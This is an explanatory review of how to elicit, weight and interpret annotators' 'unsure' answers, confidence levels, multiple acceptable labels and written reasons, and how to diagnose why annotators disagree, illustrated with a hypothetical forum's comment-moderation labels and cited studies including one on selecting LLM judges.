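Many people dislike risk and would give up some average pay to avoid losing everything. Suppose an annotator values money by its square root, so that a dollar is worth only twice as much to her as 25 cents. She would then label a comment only when c is above the square root of 0.8, or about 89%. Under Shah and Zhou's correction for this, her bonus would start at 26 cents and grow by a factor of 1.56 per correct label. But the moderators would have to know how she values money, and other annotators may value it differently. Shah and Zhou argue that it is still reasonable to assume workers try to maximize their average pay, because they complete many small tasks and their luck evens out.

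Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, predict a larger shift. Prospect theory is a psychological account of risky choices in which people weigh losses more than equal gains and overweight small probabilities. With typical values from earlier research, their formula raises a confidence threshold of 0.8 to about 0.94. They didn't test this on annotators. In the experiment with squares of dots described earlier, people adjusted too little to the payoffs, which here could mean labelling comments at less than 80% confidence. The moderators therefore can't safely assume that annotators will use the threshold built into the bonus.

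The rule is also harsh, because an annotator can work carefully through a long batch and lose the entire bonus by clicking the wrong button once, or because the moderators mislabelled a gold item. Workers in both experiments didn't complain about this in their comments, but the tasks were short and the bonuses were a matter of cents. Shah and Zhou's tasks guaranteed only 2 to 5 cents. The forum should pay a fair wage for the time and make the bonus a small extra. A guaranteed payment doesn't change the threshold for someone who maximises average pay.

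Gold items are a harder problem for the forum. The moderators can be certain about "Thanks, that fixed my printer" and "People like her are worthless", but if all the gold items are this clear, annotators may work out that doubtful comments never affect their bonus. The bonus then gives them no reason to be honest about doubtful comments, which are the ones the forum added the button for. If the moderators use "Typical of people from that part of town" as a gold item, they may penalize an annotator for a reasonable reading. The rule works better for questions with verifiable answers, such as a dog's breed, than for judgments about contempt.

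Ding and Zhou suggest a payment that needs no gold items. An annotator earns 1 unit if her label matches the combined label, nothing if it doesn't, and T units for "unsure". On the forum, if a match earned 5 cents and T were 0.8, "unsure" would earn 4 cents. However, this rewards her for predicting the other annotators' labels, so someone who recognises an insult that most people miss would earn more by labelling the comment acceptable.

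### Asking how confident people are

"Unsure" separates confidence into two levels, but annotators could report it more finely. In the bridge task, Shah and Zhou offered three:

| Answer | Bonus if right | Bonus if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely sure" | Rises by 50% | Falls to zero |
| "Moderately sure" | Rises by 40% | Halves |
| "I don't know" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With these amounts, "moderately sure" is a better choice than "I don't know" when c is above 56%, and "absolutely sure" is the best choice above 83%. Across the tasks, workers' more confident answers were more often correct.

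Asking annotators for probabilities records each person's own doubt as well as the disagreement between people, which is all that a forced choice records. Suppose five annotators each think there is a 0.6 probability that a comment breaks the rule. In a forced choice, all five flag it, and the soft label for "breaks the rule" is 1.0. If they report their probabilities instead, the average is 0.6.

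The numbers are useful only if people are well calibrated, meaning they are right about 80% of the time when they say 80%. Pavlovic and colleagues used "yes", "no" and "unsure" instead of percentages, citing psychological research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they had to give numerical ranges. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of miscalibration, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too close to the middle. Averaging won't remove an error that most annotators share. The moderators could use gold items to correct it, for example by treating Ana's "90%" as 70% if she is right only 70% of the time when she says it.

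*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) tested whether probabilities from a few people could replace single labels from many. The researchers recruited 248 people to label 1,000 small photographs, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed about. Each person chose the most likely of ten categories and gave its probability, could add a second category with its probability, and marked any categories they considered definitely wrong.

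These answers often left some probability unassigned. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the remaining 10% equally among the other categories that the person hadn't ruled out.

Classifiers trained on averages from about six people per image performed about as well as those trained on single labels from about 51. Their calibration errors were 0.203 and 0.201, respectively, compared with 0.277 for classifiers trained on the original single label. When the researchers trained on individual answers instead of averages, the six-person data did slightly better than the 51-person data (0.184 versus 0.194).

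The probabilities took a median of 32 seconds per image to collect, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single label. Six people giving probabilities therefore needed about 192 seconds per image in total, while 51 people giving single labels needed about 92. Collins and colleagues conclude that the advantage of collecting probabilities is unclear once they count time. Their method makes most sense when annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists.

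The exact percentages may also matter less than the choice of categories. When the researchers ignored the percentages and gave each person's top two categories equal weight, the calibration error hardly changed (0.180 versus 0.184), although some other scores were slightly worse. They had asked people to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might answer, so the percentages may partly be predictions of disagreement.

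Giving a probability would take less time on the forum, which has only two labels. Whether it is worth collecting depends on how many labels are wrong. In *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, Calma and colleagues (2018) found that adding confidence ratings to labels helped more as the number of misclassified items increased. Three levels of confidence are probably enough for the forum, provided the moderators check how often labels at each level are right.

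### Four ways to count "unsure"

Once the answers are in, the moderators have to decide what an unsure answer counts as. Suppose five annotators label four comments:

| Comment | Flag | Pass | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that fixed my printer" | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "That's a stupid argument" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Typical of people from that part of town" | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "People like her are worthless" | 5 | 0 | 0 |

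The moderators could drop the unsure answers, keep "unsure" as a third label, split each unsure answer equally between the two labels, or replace it with a label from another annotator. For the last method, we assume that the new annotators flag the stupid argument once and pass it once, and flag the remark about the part of town once and pass it twice.

The two clear comments get the same labels every time. For the other two, this table gives the majority label, with the soft label's weight on "breaks the rule" in brackets. Raw agreement is the share of matching pairs of answers, averaged over all four comments. When the moderators split unsure answers, a pair that includes an unsure answer counts as half a match.

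| Treatment of "unsure" | "Stupid argument" | "Part of town" | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Pass (0.33) | Flag (1.00) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Keep as a label | Pass and unsure tie (0.20) | Unsure (0.40) | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Split equally | Pass (0.40) | Flag (0.70) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Ask someone else | Pass (0.40) | Flag (0.60) | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Dropping the unsure answers raises alpha from 0.49 to 0.75, although nobody has changed their mind. Three of the five annotators were unsure about the comment on the part of town, but the other two flagged it, so without the unsure answers it looks as clear as "People like her are worthless". Asking other people gives the lowest alpha because they disagree in a way that the unsure answers had hidden.

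Dropping a missing answer is reasonable when it reveals nothing about the item. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) reports on three annotators who marked emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of them left all but 184 blank, even though she could have selected "no emotion". The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Counting her blanks as "no emotion" gave agreement of about 0.08 with each of the other two annotators. Using only the 184 sentences she labelled gave 0.38 and 0.40.

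The researchers attribute the blanks to her limited engagement with the task, so they left the blanks out of the soft labels. Even so, leaving them out changed the sample. The other two annotators also agreed more on those 184 sentences (0.49) than on the whole book (0.38). A deliberate "unsure" differs from a blank because the annotator has read the comment and reported a difficulty.

Splitting keeps that doubt in the soft label but assumes that "unsure" means fifty-fifty. If moderators review a sample of unsure comments and find that 75% break the rule, they should give "breaks the rule" a weight of 0.75. Pavlovic and colleagues used a variant for their ten digits. When an annotator answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1, the researchers gave "unsure" either full weight, making the two digits equally likely, or half weight, making 7 twice as likely as 1.

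The forum pays 5 cents per answer and 40 cents for a moderator's review, so sending comments marked unsure to a second annotator saves money if she can settle more than one in eight. The moderators should stop after one extra attempt, though. If they keep asking until somebody gives a label, it will come from the most confident annotator, who may be the least careful. Shah and Zhou suggest using the pattern of unsure answers to choose which items go to an expert or to more annotators.

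Whichever method the moderators choose, they should report agreement both with and without the unsure answers. They should also report coverage, the share of requested answers that are actual labels. Here coverage is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so readers can see that the alpha of 0.75 was calculated without a quarter of the answers.

### Estimating what each person's "unsure" means

The methods above treat everyone's unsure answers alike. A model that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, describes such models as a milestone beyond majority voting. The model assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom, engagement and other states, used it in four steps:

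1. Estimate the correct label of each item from everyone's answers.
2. Use those labels to estimate each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

In the version that *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) sets out, each annotator has a set probability of answering an item, which doesn't depend on its true label. A missing answer therefore carries no information about that label. Shah and Zhou note that this is wrong for unsure answers, because people press the button more often on difficult items. One fix is to treat "unsure" as a third possible answer and estimate how often each annotator gives it for each true label. Suppose Ana's rates are:

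| Ana's answer | If the comment breaks the rule | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60% | 5% |
| Pass | 10% | 85% |
| Unsure | 30% | 10% |

If 30% of all comments break the rule, the probability that one does after Ana presses "unsure" is:

(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 0.56

Her unsure answer nearly doubles the probability that the comment breaks the rule, because she is three times as likely to be unsure about a comment that breaks it as about one that doesn't. If Ben is unsure equally often about both kinds of comment, an unsure answer from him leaves the probability at 0.30, as if the moderators had dropped it.

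The model can be badly wrong when everyone is unsure for the same reason, because it assumes that annotators' answers are independent given the true label. If five annotators with Ana's rates all answer "unsure" on "Typical of people from that part of town", the model puts the probability that the comment breaks the rule at 99%, even though nobody flagged it. The five answers might all reflect one ambiguity in the comment, but the model treats them as five separate pieces of evidence.

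The third answer also raises the number of rates to estimate for each annotator from two to four, so the model needs more answers per person. If each annotator labels only a few comments, the moderators would do better to use one set of "unsure" rates for everyone. They should also send a comment to a moderator when most annotators are unsure about it, whatever probability the model gives.

### Training on the answers

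Some evidence suggests that unsure answers are useful for training. *DualLabel*, by Chang, He and colleagues, describes work by Takeoka and colleagues in which a model that learned from unsure answers did better than conventional models that did not use them. This is because unsure items tend to lie near the boundary where the correct label changes, so they help a classifier locate it.

Pavlovic and colleagues measured the benefit of soft labels more carefully than earlier studies had. Collecting new answers can improve a classifier just by correcting wrong labels, so they compared classifiers trained on soft labels with classifiers trained on the new majority labels. Soft labels raised accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points on ordinary handwritten digits and 4 to 7 points on artificial blends of two digits.

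The classifiers' probabilities improved more. Soft labels brought one network's probabilities closer to people's answers. The gap, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on ordinary digits that people had disagreed about, and from 0.91 to 0.48 on disputed blends. An average of six answers per image was enough for these gains.

It is unclear how much of this came from the unsure option. Counting "unsure" answers at half rather than full weight changed accuracy on disputed images by less than two points, and the main comparisons did not include soft labels that left those answers out. The researchers also tested the classifiers' probabilities against soft labels built the same way as the training labels, which favours soft-label training.

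The gains may be smaller for comments than for digits. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found that soft labels from a few annotators slightly improved calibration on subjective tasks but made little difference to F1 scores. Better calibration could still help the forum if it hides comments only when the classifier is very confident and sends the rest to moderators. It would then hide the remark about the part of town if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.98, but send it to a moderator at 0.6.

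Developers sometimes train a classifier on majority labels and adjust its confidence afterwards. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that this adjustment tends to understate annotators' uncertainty if it also uses majority labels, and that the error grows as annotators disagree more. Adjusting with one annotator's label per item worked as well as adjusting with the full distribution of answers. The forum can do this only if it has kept the individual answers.

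## Letting annotators give several answers, reasons and comments

The moderators learn from an "unsure" answer that an annotator hesitated, but not which labels she would have accepted or why. They could find out more by letting annotators select several labels, asking them to justify their choices, or giving them a comment box. All of these take time, and some can make annotators disagree more.

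### Selecting every reasonable label

An annotator may understand "Typical of people from that part of town" and still think either label is reasonable. The labels she considers reasonable are her response set. A forced choice makes her leave one out, so the moderators never see it.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations and an annotator may consider more than one rating correct. The project's GitHub page lists three causes: missing context, a vague definition of what annotators are rating, and fundamental disagreement between people.

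To collect response sets, the moderators would replace the two buttons with two tick boxes and ask annotators to tick every label they consider reasonable. Here is how three invented groups of ten annotators might see the remark about the part of town:

| | Only "breaks the rule" is reasonable | Only "does not break the rule" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | What people choose if both are reasonable | Flags in a forced choice |
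|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 2 | 6 | Flag | 8 |
| Group B | 2 | 2 | 6 | Pass | 2 |
| Group C | 8 | 2 | 0 | – | 8 |

Groups A and B have the same response sets, but when forced to choose, group A gives eight flags and group B gives two. Groups A and C produce the same soft label, 0.8 for "breaks the rule", although most people in group A would have accepted either answer and nobody in group C would. Recruiting more annotators with the same habits would not reveal this difference.

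Guerdan and colleagues turn response sets into decisions with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a comment counts as rule-breaking when more than half of the annotators include "breaks the rule" in their response sets. In all three groups, 80% do, but 80% of groups A and B also accept "does not break the rule", compared with 20% of group C. A forum that deletes comments automatically should therefore look at both percentages, and might delete the comment only if its annotators answered like group C.

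### Choosing an automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues wanted to improve how developers choose automated judges, language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge whose ratings best match people's forced choices. This can go wrong if the judge and the people resolve doubtful items differently.

Suppose the forum tests two judges on 100 comments, and its annotators pass every comment that could reasonably get either label:

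| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 comments that clearly break the rule | Flags all 20 | Flags 10 |
| 50 comments that clearly do not | Passes all 50 | Passes all 50 |
| 30 comments that could get either label | Flags all 30 | Passes all 30 |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement with people's response sets, if both judges tick both labels for the last 30 | 100% | 90% |

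Judge 2 ranks higher on forced choices, although it misses half of the clear violations. Judge 1 ranks higher on response sets, which also let the moderators decide what to do with the 30 doubtful comments.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two methods on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In one comparison on the GitHub page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. The researchers measured performance by decisions they derived from response sets, which favours their method. Someone who wants to know what people would pick when they have to choose one answer might prefer a different judge.

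Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers' software can estimate response sets from them. To do this, it needs a figure for how many of the people who chose "acceptable" would also have accepted "toxic". An example on the GitHub page, for comments on news sites, uses 0.4. If three of the forum's ten annotators flag a comment and seven pass it, the estimated share who accept "breaks the rule" is:

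0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

This is above a threshold of 0.5. If the moderators assumed 0.2 instead of 0.4, the share would be 0.44, below the threshold. They can avoid guessing by collecting some ratings in both formats. Guerdan and colleagues consider about 100 such pairs enough for a reasonable estimate.

They expect response sets to take less effort on simple yes-or-no tasks, because people no longer have to struggle to choose a single answer, and more effort when there are many options to consider, but they acknowledge that this needs more research. Careless ticking does little harm when the aim is to rank judges, since the same human errors count against all of them. It matters more when the aim is to measure how much rule-breaking the forum has. An annotator can also tick both boxes every time to save effort, just as she can always press "unsure".

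### Asking for a reason

A response set does not show why an annotator would accept a label. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had workers on Mechanical Turk rate how relevant web pages were to a search query, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, workers gave only a rating, and in another they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. The researchers collected over 10,000 ratings in total.

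Workers who had to paste in an excerpt gave more accurate ratings, measured against expert assessments. The researchers didn't use the excerpts to calculate accuracy, so the improvement came from asking for them. The version without excerpts was a fair comparison because it slightly outperformed an earlier, carefully designed task by Hosseini and colleagues (2012), in which combined ratings were right 80 to 82% of the time.

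Choosing an excerpt added little time for workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. They took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. However, these workers had chosen to continue, so they may have been faster than most. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), an extended account of the same research, describes a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues in which giving reasons doubled the annotation time. In that study, a researcher and two students highlighted several phrases in each film review instead of choosing one excerpt.

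If the forum pays annotators for their time, asking for reasons could raise the cost of 10,000 labels from $500 to between about $537 and $1,000.

A program can easily check an excerpt by confirming that the words appear in the original text. But excerpts are less useful for the forum than for web pages. Most comments are short, and highlighting "people from that part of town" doesn't explain why the annotator considers the phrase contemptuous. If she finds a comment acceptable, there may be nothing to highlight. The moderators would learn more from a sentence in her own words, although they would have to read it to check that it made sense.

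### Why reasons improve labels

Kutlu and colleagues suggest that asking annotators for reasons could help in three ways. Annotators may think more carefully if they have to justify an answer. They also have less incentive to cheat, because inventing a plausible reason for a random label takes about as much work as doing the task properly, and a bad reason is easy to spot. The reasons may also help to identify or correct bad labels.

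The researchers ignored the text of the excerpts at first, so it can't explain the initial improvement, but using it helped further. The combined ratings became more accurate when the researchers dropped ratings whose excerpts had little overlap with other workers' excerpts. They also became more accurate when a second worker checked the first worker's rating and excerpt, even with the same total number of workers and the same cost.

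Both methods are riskier for the forum. An annotator who notices a coded insult that others miss will highlight different words, and a filter based on overlap would discard her label. A second annotator who sees someone else's answer may accept it, as many annotators did when Schroeder and colleagues pre-highlighted GPT-4's suggestions.

It is harder to tell whether requiring an excerpt made workers think more carefully or cheat less, because the experiment only compared ratings with and without the requirement. Careless workers may also have avoided or abandoned the longer task, which would improve the average even if nobody changed how they worked. McDonnell and colleagues deliberately did not screen workers beforehand, so many may have been careless. The improvement would probably be smaller for a forum with a small team of trained annotators.

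The moderators could test this by randomly assigning annotators to give no reasons, reasons that nobody will check, or reasons that a moderator will check. If unchecked reasons improve the labels, a likely explanation is that giving reasons makes annotators think more carefully. Any further improvement from checking would suggest that some annotators put in less effort when nobody checked. The moderators should record who leaves each group. They should not describe the unchecked reasons as worthless, because Chandler and Kapelner's workers became less accurate when they believed their work would be discarded.

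Reasons can also help explain why ratings differ, even when they do not improve the labels. In a pilot study, McDonnell and colleagues found that workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the expert ratings meant to serve as the answer key. The experts had left no reasons, and the researchers never worked out why the ratings differed. They used another dataset for their main study.

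### Comments and questions

A required reason explains one label, but annotators can use an open comment to point out a problem the moderators had not thought to ask about. The forum could offer a third answer, "Other, please explain", for forum comments that neither label fits. It could also give annotators a way to ask questions while they work and a feedback form when they finish.

Little has been published on how many annotators use comment boxes. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) gave 25 annotators an optional comment field for each dialogue they labelled, but do not report how often the annotators used it. McDonnell and colleagues describe the experience of Alonso (2009), who recommended optional feedback. Some workers wrote about particular items, but the responses were too varied to check easily. When feedback was compulsory, many workers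 submitted unhelpful text.

Annotators may leave the comment box empty even when something is unclear, because typing takes time. At the $13.72 an hour that workers in Huang and colleagues' survey wanted, 30 seconds of typing is worth about 11 cents, more than twice what the forum pays for a label. The moderators should pay for useful comments. McDonnell and colleagues told workers in their pilots that they might pay a bonus for feedback, and learned that their detailed instructions frustrated workers because the definitions took a long time to read and left people less sure which category a page belonged in.

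Asking annotators questions and discussing comments with them can reveal more than a box on a form. For *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired a small team to label 11,973 comments from news sites. One of the six labels, "alienation", is close to the forum's rule because it covers language that treats an opposing person or group as inferior or less human. The team met a researcher every week to discuss difficult comments and completed a survey and interviews at the end.

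The weekly agreement scores showed which labels caused the most disagreement, but not why. In their feedback, annotators said that they lacked background knowledge about subjects such as Canadian politics and Catholic teachings, and that some definitions were too narrow or too open to interpretation. They were still finding new problems with the definitions weeks after they began.

Agreement was also higher than in an earlier dataset of similar size, whose annotators had no way to give feedback. Krippendorff's alpha for alienation was 0.544, compared with 0.309 in the earlier dataset, and across five labels it was 0.248 higher on average. But the two groups of annotators differed in many other ways. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues interviewed theirs before hiring them, trained them in three 90-minute sessions, and paid them by the hour. People who discuss examples every week may also learn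 to give the same answers without becoming more accurate. The comparison supports the approach as a whole, which the researchers admit is slow and expensive, but it can't show how much the questions contributed.

A closing questionnaire can reveal that annotators find the work more demanding even as they get faster. Markiewicz and colleagues had their annotators label the same 30 dialogues at the start and end of the project. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, but the annotators' average score on a standard six-item workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6 out of 120. They reported more mental demand, effort and frustration.

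None of these projects gave a comment box to only a random subset of annotators. Controlled tests of an "Other, please explain" answer or a closing form are also hard to find. There is therefore much better evidence that comments help moderators find problems than that writing them improves annotators' own labels.

Researchers summarise large numbers of comments by coding them, which means sorting them into categories. Markiewicz and colleagues wrote their categories by hand, had a language model apply them to annotators' free-text descriptions of the dialogues, and asked experts to check the results. The model's input did not indicate whether a description came from the start or the end of the project, so this could not influence its coding.

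Suppose the forum receives 60 comments:

| Code | Comments | Annotators who wrote them | Items they concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult is aimed at an argument | 24 | 3 | 22 |
| The author is quoting someone else's insult | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| An unfamiliar word or name | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| A technical problem | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Insults to arguments account for 40% of the comments, but only three people wrote them. Many more people noticed the quoted insults, but these appear in just five items. Neither figure measures how common a problem is, because most annotators who encounter one may write nothing. To estimate that, the moderators would have to check a random sample of items for the same problem. They should also have two people code some of the comments independently before they rely on the categories.

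### Asking about annotators' own experience

The moderators could also ask annotators about themselves before they start. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether people label possible hate speech differently when they reflect on their own lives. In the study, 104 people in the United States and Canada each rated ten invented posts about immigration, religion or gender, from 1 ("not harmful") to 5 ("clearly harmful").

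Sixty people first read a short story about a local controversy related to their topic, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them about their experiences, in a conversation of up to five turns. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could consult while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling the posts. Both groups had to write at least 50 words to justify each label, so the experiment does not test whether written reasons help.

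| | Asked about experience | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| "Clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| "Not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Mean entropy per post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Median session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |

Entropy measures how widely people's answers are spread over the labels. If p is the share of people who choose a label, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the labels. It is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and reaches its maximum, about 2.32 bits for five labels, when people divide equally among them. The control group was therefore already close to the maximum. Munir and colleagues chose posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently, which also explains why both alphas are so low. The effects would probably be smaller on ordinary comments.

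The difference in harm ratings was larger than expected by chance (p = 0.029 when each person counts once). The two groups had different mixes of topics, but this cannot be the main explanation, because 25 of the 30 posts received a higher average rating from people who had talked about their experience. Group size may also have affected the entropy comparison, since small samples tend to make entropy look too low and the control group for the immigration posts had 20 people, compared with 36 in the other group. A standard correction for this would remove only about 0.02 of the 0.17-bit difference.

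Perhaps people gave higher harm ratings because the conversation suggested that the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues take the higher entropy as evidence against this, since a shared hint should make people's ratings more alike. But if only some people respond to a hint, entropy can still rise because their answers move away from everyone else's. The pattern also varied by topic. For posts about religion, the mean rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed roughly the same, as might happen if most people followed the same hint. For posts about gender, the mean barely changed (2.94 and 2.88) but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. This looks more like ratings moving in opposite directions, although each topic had only a handful of posts.

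Two researchers coded 240 of the written reasons, from 24 participants. People who had talked about their experience appealed to their own lives, membership of a group or familiar patterns of rhetoric in 50.8% of their reasons, compared with 20.8% in the control group. The share of reasons that relied only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%. Both groups committed to a single reading about as often, so the people who had talked about their experience had not simply become more hesitant.

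### When more disagreement is a loss

Asking annotators for more information can reduce or increase disagreement. Groups A and B in the first table disagree when they must choose one label but agree completely when they can tick both. Munir and colleagues' method increased disagreement, and whether that is bad depends on what the forum wants the labels for.

Annotators who reason from their own lives are likely to apply different definitions, which is a drawback for a filter that enforces the forum's written rule. The higher harm ratings would also make the filter stricter without any change in the rule. If an annotator's experience helps her recognise a coded insult, the moderators can learn about it from her reason or comment and share it with everyone.

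If the forum instead wants to know how its members react to a comment, more disagreement may be useful. Labels from a control group that mostly reads posts literally could hide differences that matter to members. Munir and colleagues argue that inattention did not cause the extra disagreement, since people neither wrote shorter reasons nor spent less time on each post. But the chatbot, or the account it helped to produce, may still have influenced them. The researchers acknowledge this risk and warn that someone could use such a method to manufacture the labels they want. The conversation also takes emotional effort as well as time, since several participants described discrimination or religious hostility.

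The moderators could show annotators the same comments a few weeks later, without repeating the conversation, to find out whether the extra disagreement reflects lasting views. They would need a control group, because people change their answers anyway. When Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators relabelled their 30 dialogues, agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators.

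## Finding out why annotators disagree

Suppose six of the forum's ten annotators flag a comment and four pass it. The moderators could rewrite the rule, add a label, retrain someone, show more of the conversation or accept the disagreement. The best response depends on why the annotators disagreed. For example, a clearer rule won't prevent someone from clicking the wrong button, and retraining does little if the rule can be read two ways.

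Misjudging why annotators disagree can also hurt them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated every label with low agreement as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are unclear or that nobody could have labelled the items.

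Some evidence suggests that matching the remedy to the cause works. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) treats ambiguity in an item and disagreement between people as separate sources of uncertainty, with a different intervention for each. It tested this approach on ratings of word similarity and of toxicity in online comments. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%. In a simulation, treating every item the same way reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other.

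### Six possible causes

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that annotators' different answers can reveal the range of reasonable interpretations of an item. They trace disagreement to three places: the content, the guidelines and the annotators. For the forum, it helps to divide these further:

| Cause | Example on the forum |
|---|---|
| Careless error | An annotator means to pass "Thanks, that fixed my printer" but clicks the wrong button |
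| Hard item | The insult is a pun that takes some working out |
| Item with two readings | "Typical of people from that part of town" |
| Unclear instructions | A comment quotes an insult to condemn it, and the rule doesn't mention quotations |
| Missing category | An advert for watches demeans nobody but doesn't belong on the forum |
| Different values or knowledge | Only some annotators think that mocking a person's politics demeans them |

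Harvey and colleagues use a slightly different list: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and identity. They use "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label, and "impossibility" for cases where the item doesn't. Many other researchers call an unclear item ambiguous, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses. A missing category would count as ambiguity here, since Harvey and colleagues suggest refining the labels as one remedy for ambiguity. "Identity" covers labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as a chatbot answering when a project wants people's preferences. Such labels don't necessarily cause disagreement.

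The most detailed breakdown comes from natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes squeezing about 40,000 people into a place that is "not large enough", and the second is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of five annotators thought the second sentence followed from the first, and two thought it contradicted the first, because 40,000 people can seem like many or few.

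Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 400 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and sorted the possible causes of disagreement into ten categories. They found at least one cause in 389 pairs. In 63% of these, the only causes were in the meaning of the sentences, such as a vague word or a likely but uncertain inference. In 18%, the only causes were gaps in the guidelines, and in 14%, they were annotators' habits, such as overlooking a small addition to the second sentence. The rest had a mixture of these causes.

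Those percentages cover only pairs that had divided the original annotators, with just three of the five agreeing on each. The researchers inferred the causes from the sentences and labels instead of asking the annotators. When a second linguist joined to code another 110 pairs, the two coders' agreement was good but not perfect, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69.

In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) point out that there is no established method for telling whether disagreement comes from ambiguous content rather than from unclear guidelines or annotators' behaviour. The moderators therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence.

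### How divided the annotators are

They can start by finding the comments with the highest entropy, the measure of spread that Munir and colleagues used. For a comment that nine annotators pass and one flags, it is:

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. To interpret these values, the moderators need to know how much disagreement to expect from slips alone. The last column below assumes that every comment is clear and that each annotator independently gives the wrong label 5% of the time.

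| Split among ten annotators | Entropy | Chance of a split at least this close from slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 bits | 40% |
| 8 to 2 | 0.72 bits | 9% |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 bits | 1.2% |
| 6 to 4 | 0.97 bits | 0.1% |
| 5 to 5 | 1 bit | Under 0.01% |

Of 1,000 clear comments, slips would leave about 400 without a unanimous label, but only about one would split as closely as six to four. A single dissenter is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the comment or the rule. *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame* warns that interpreting patterns of disagreement can resemble "tea-leaf-reading" without a statistical foundation.

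Entropy doesn't show why people disagreed. Jiang and de Marneffe describe two ways the same split can arise. In one pair, a speaker calls something absurd and "Sir James nodded again". Annotators had to decide whether it follows that Sir James thinks it absurd. Of 100 people, 63 said it did, and 35 said it was neither implied nor contradicted. Perhaps they all thought he probably agreed but differed over whether "probably" was enough. In other pairs, people seem to have understood the sentence differently, and each may have been quite certain. The moderators could distinguish these cases by asking annotators for probabilities or letting them tick both labels. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest similar tests but did not run them.

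Low entropy doesn't prove that a comment is clear, either, because annotators can all settle on one reading without noticing the other. For 18% of the pairs with a vague or ambiguous word, at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label.

### Which labels people confuse

When a task has more than two labels, the moderators can count how often annotators disagreed over each pair of labels. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, did this for 3,565 tweets that three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, had labelled as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The annotators disagreed between negative and neutral 1,448 times, and between positive and neutral, the next most common pair, 420 times.

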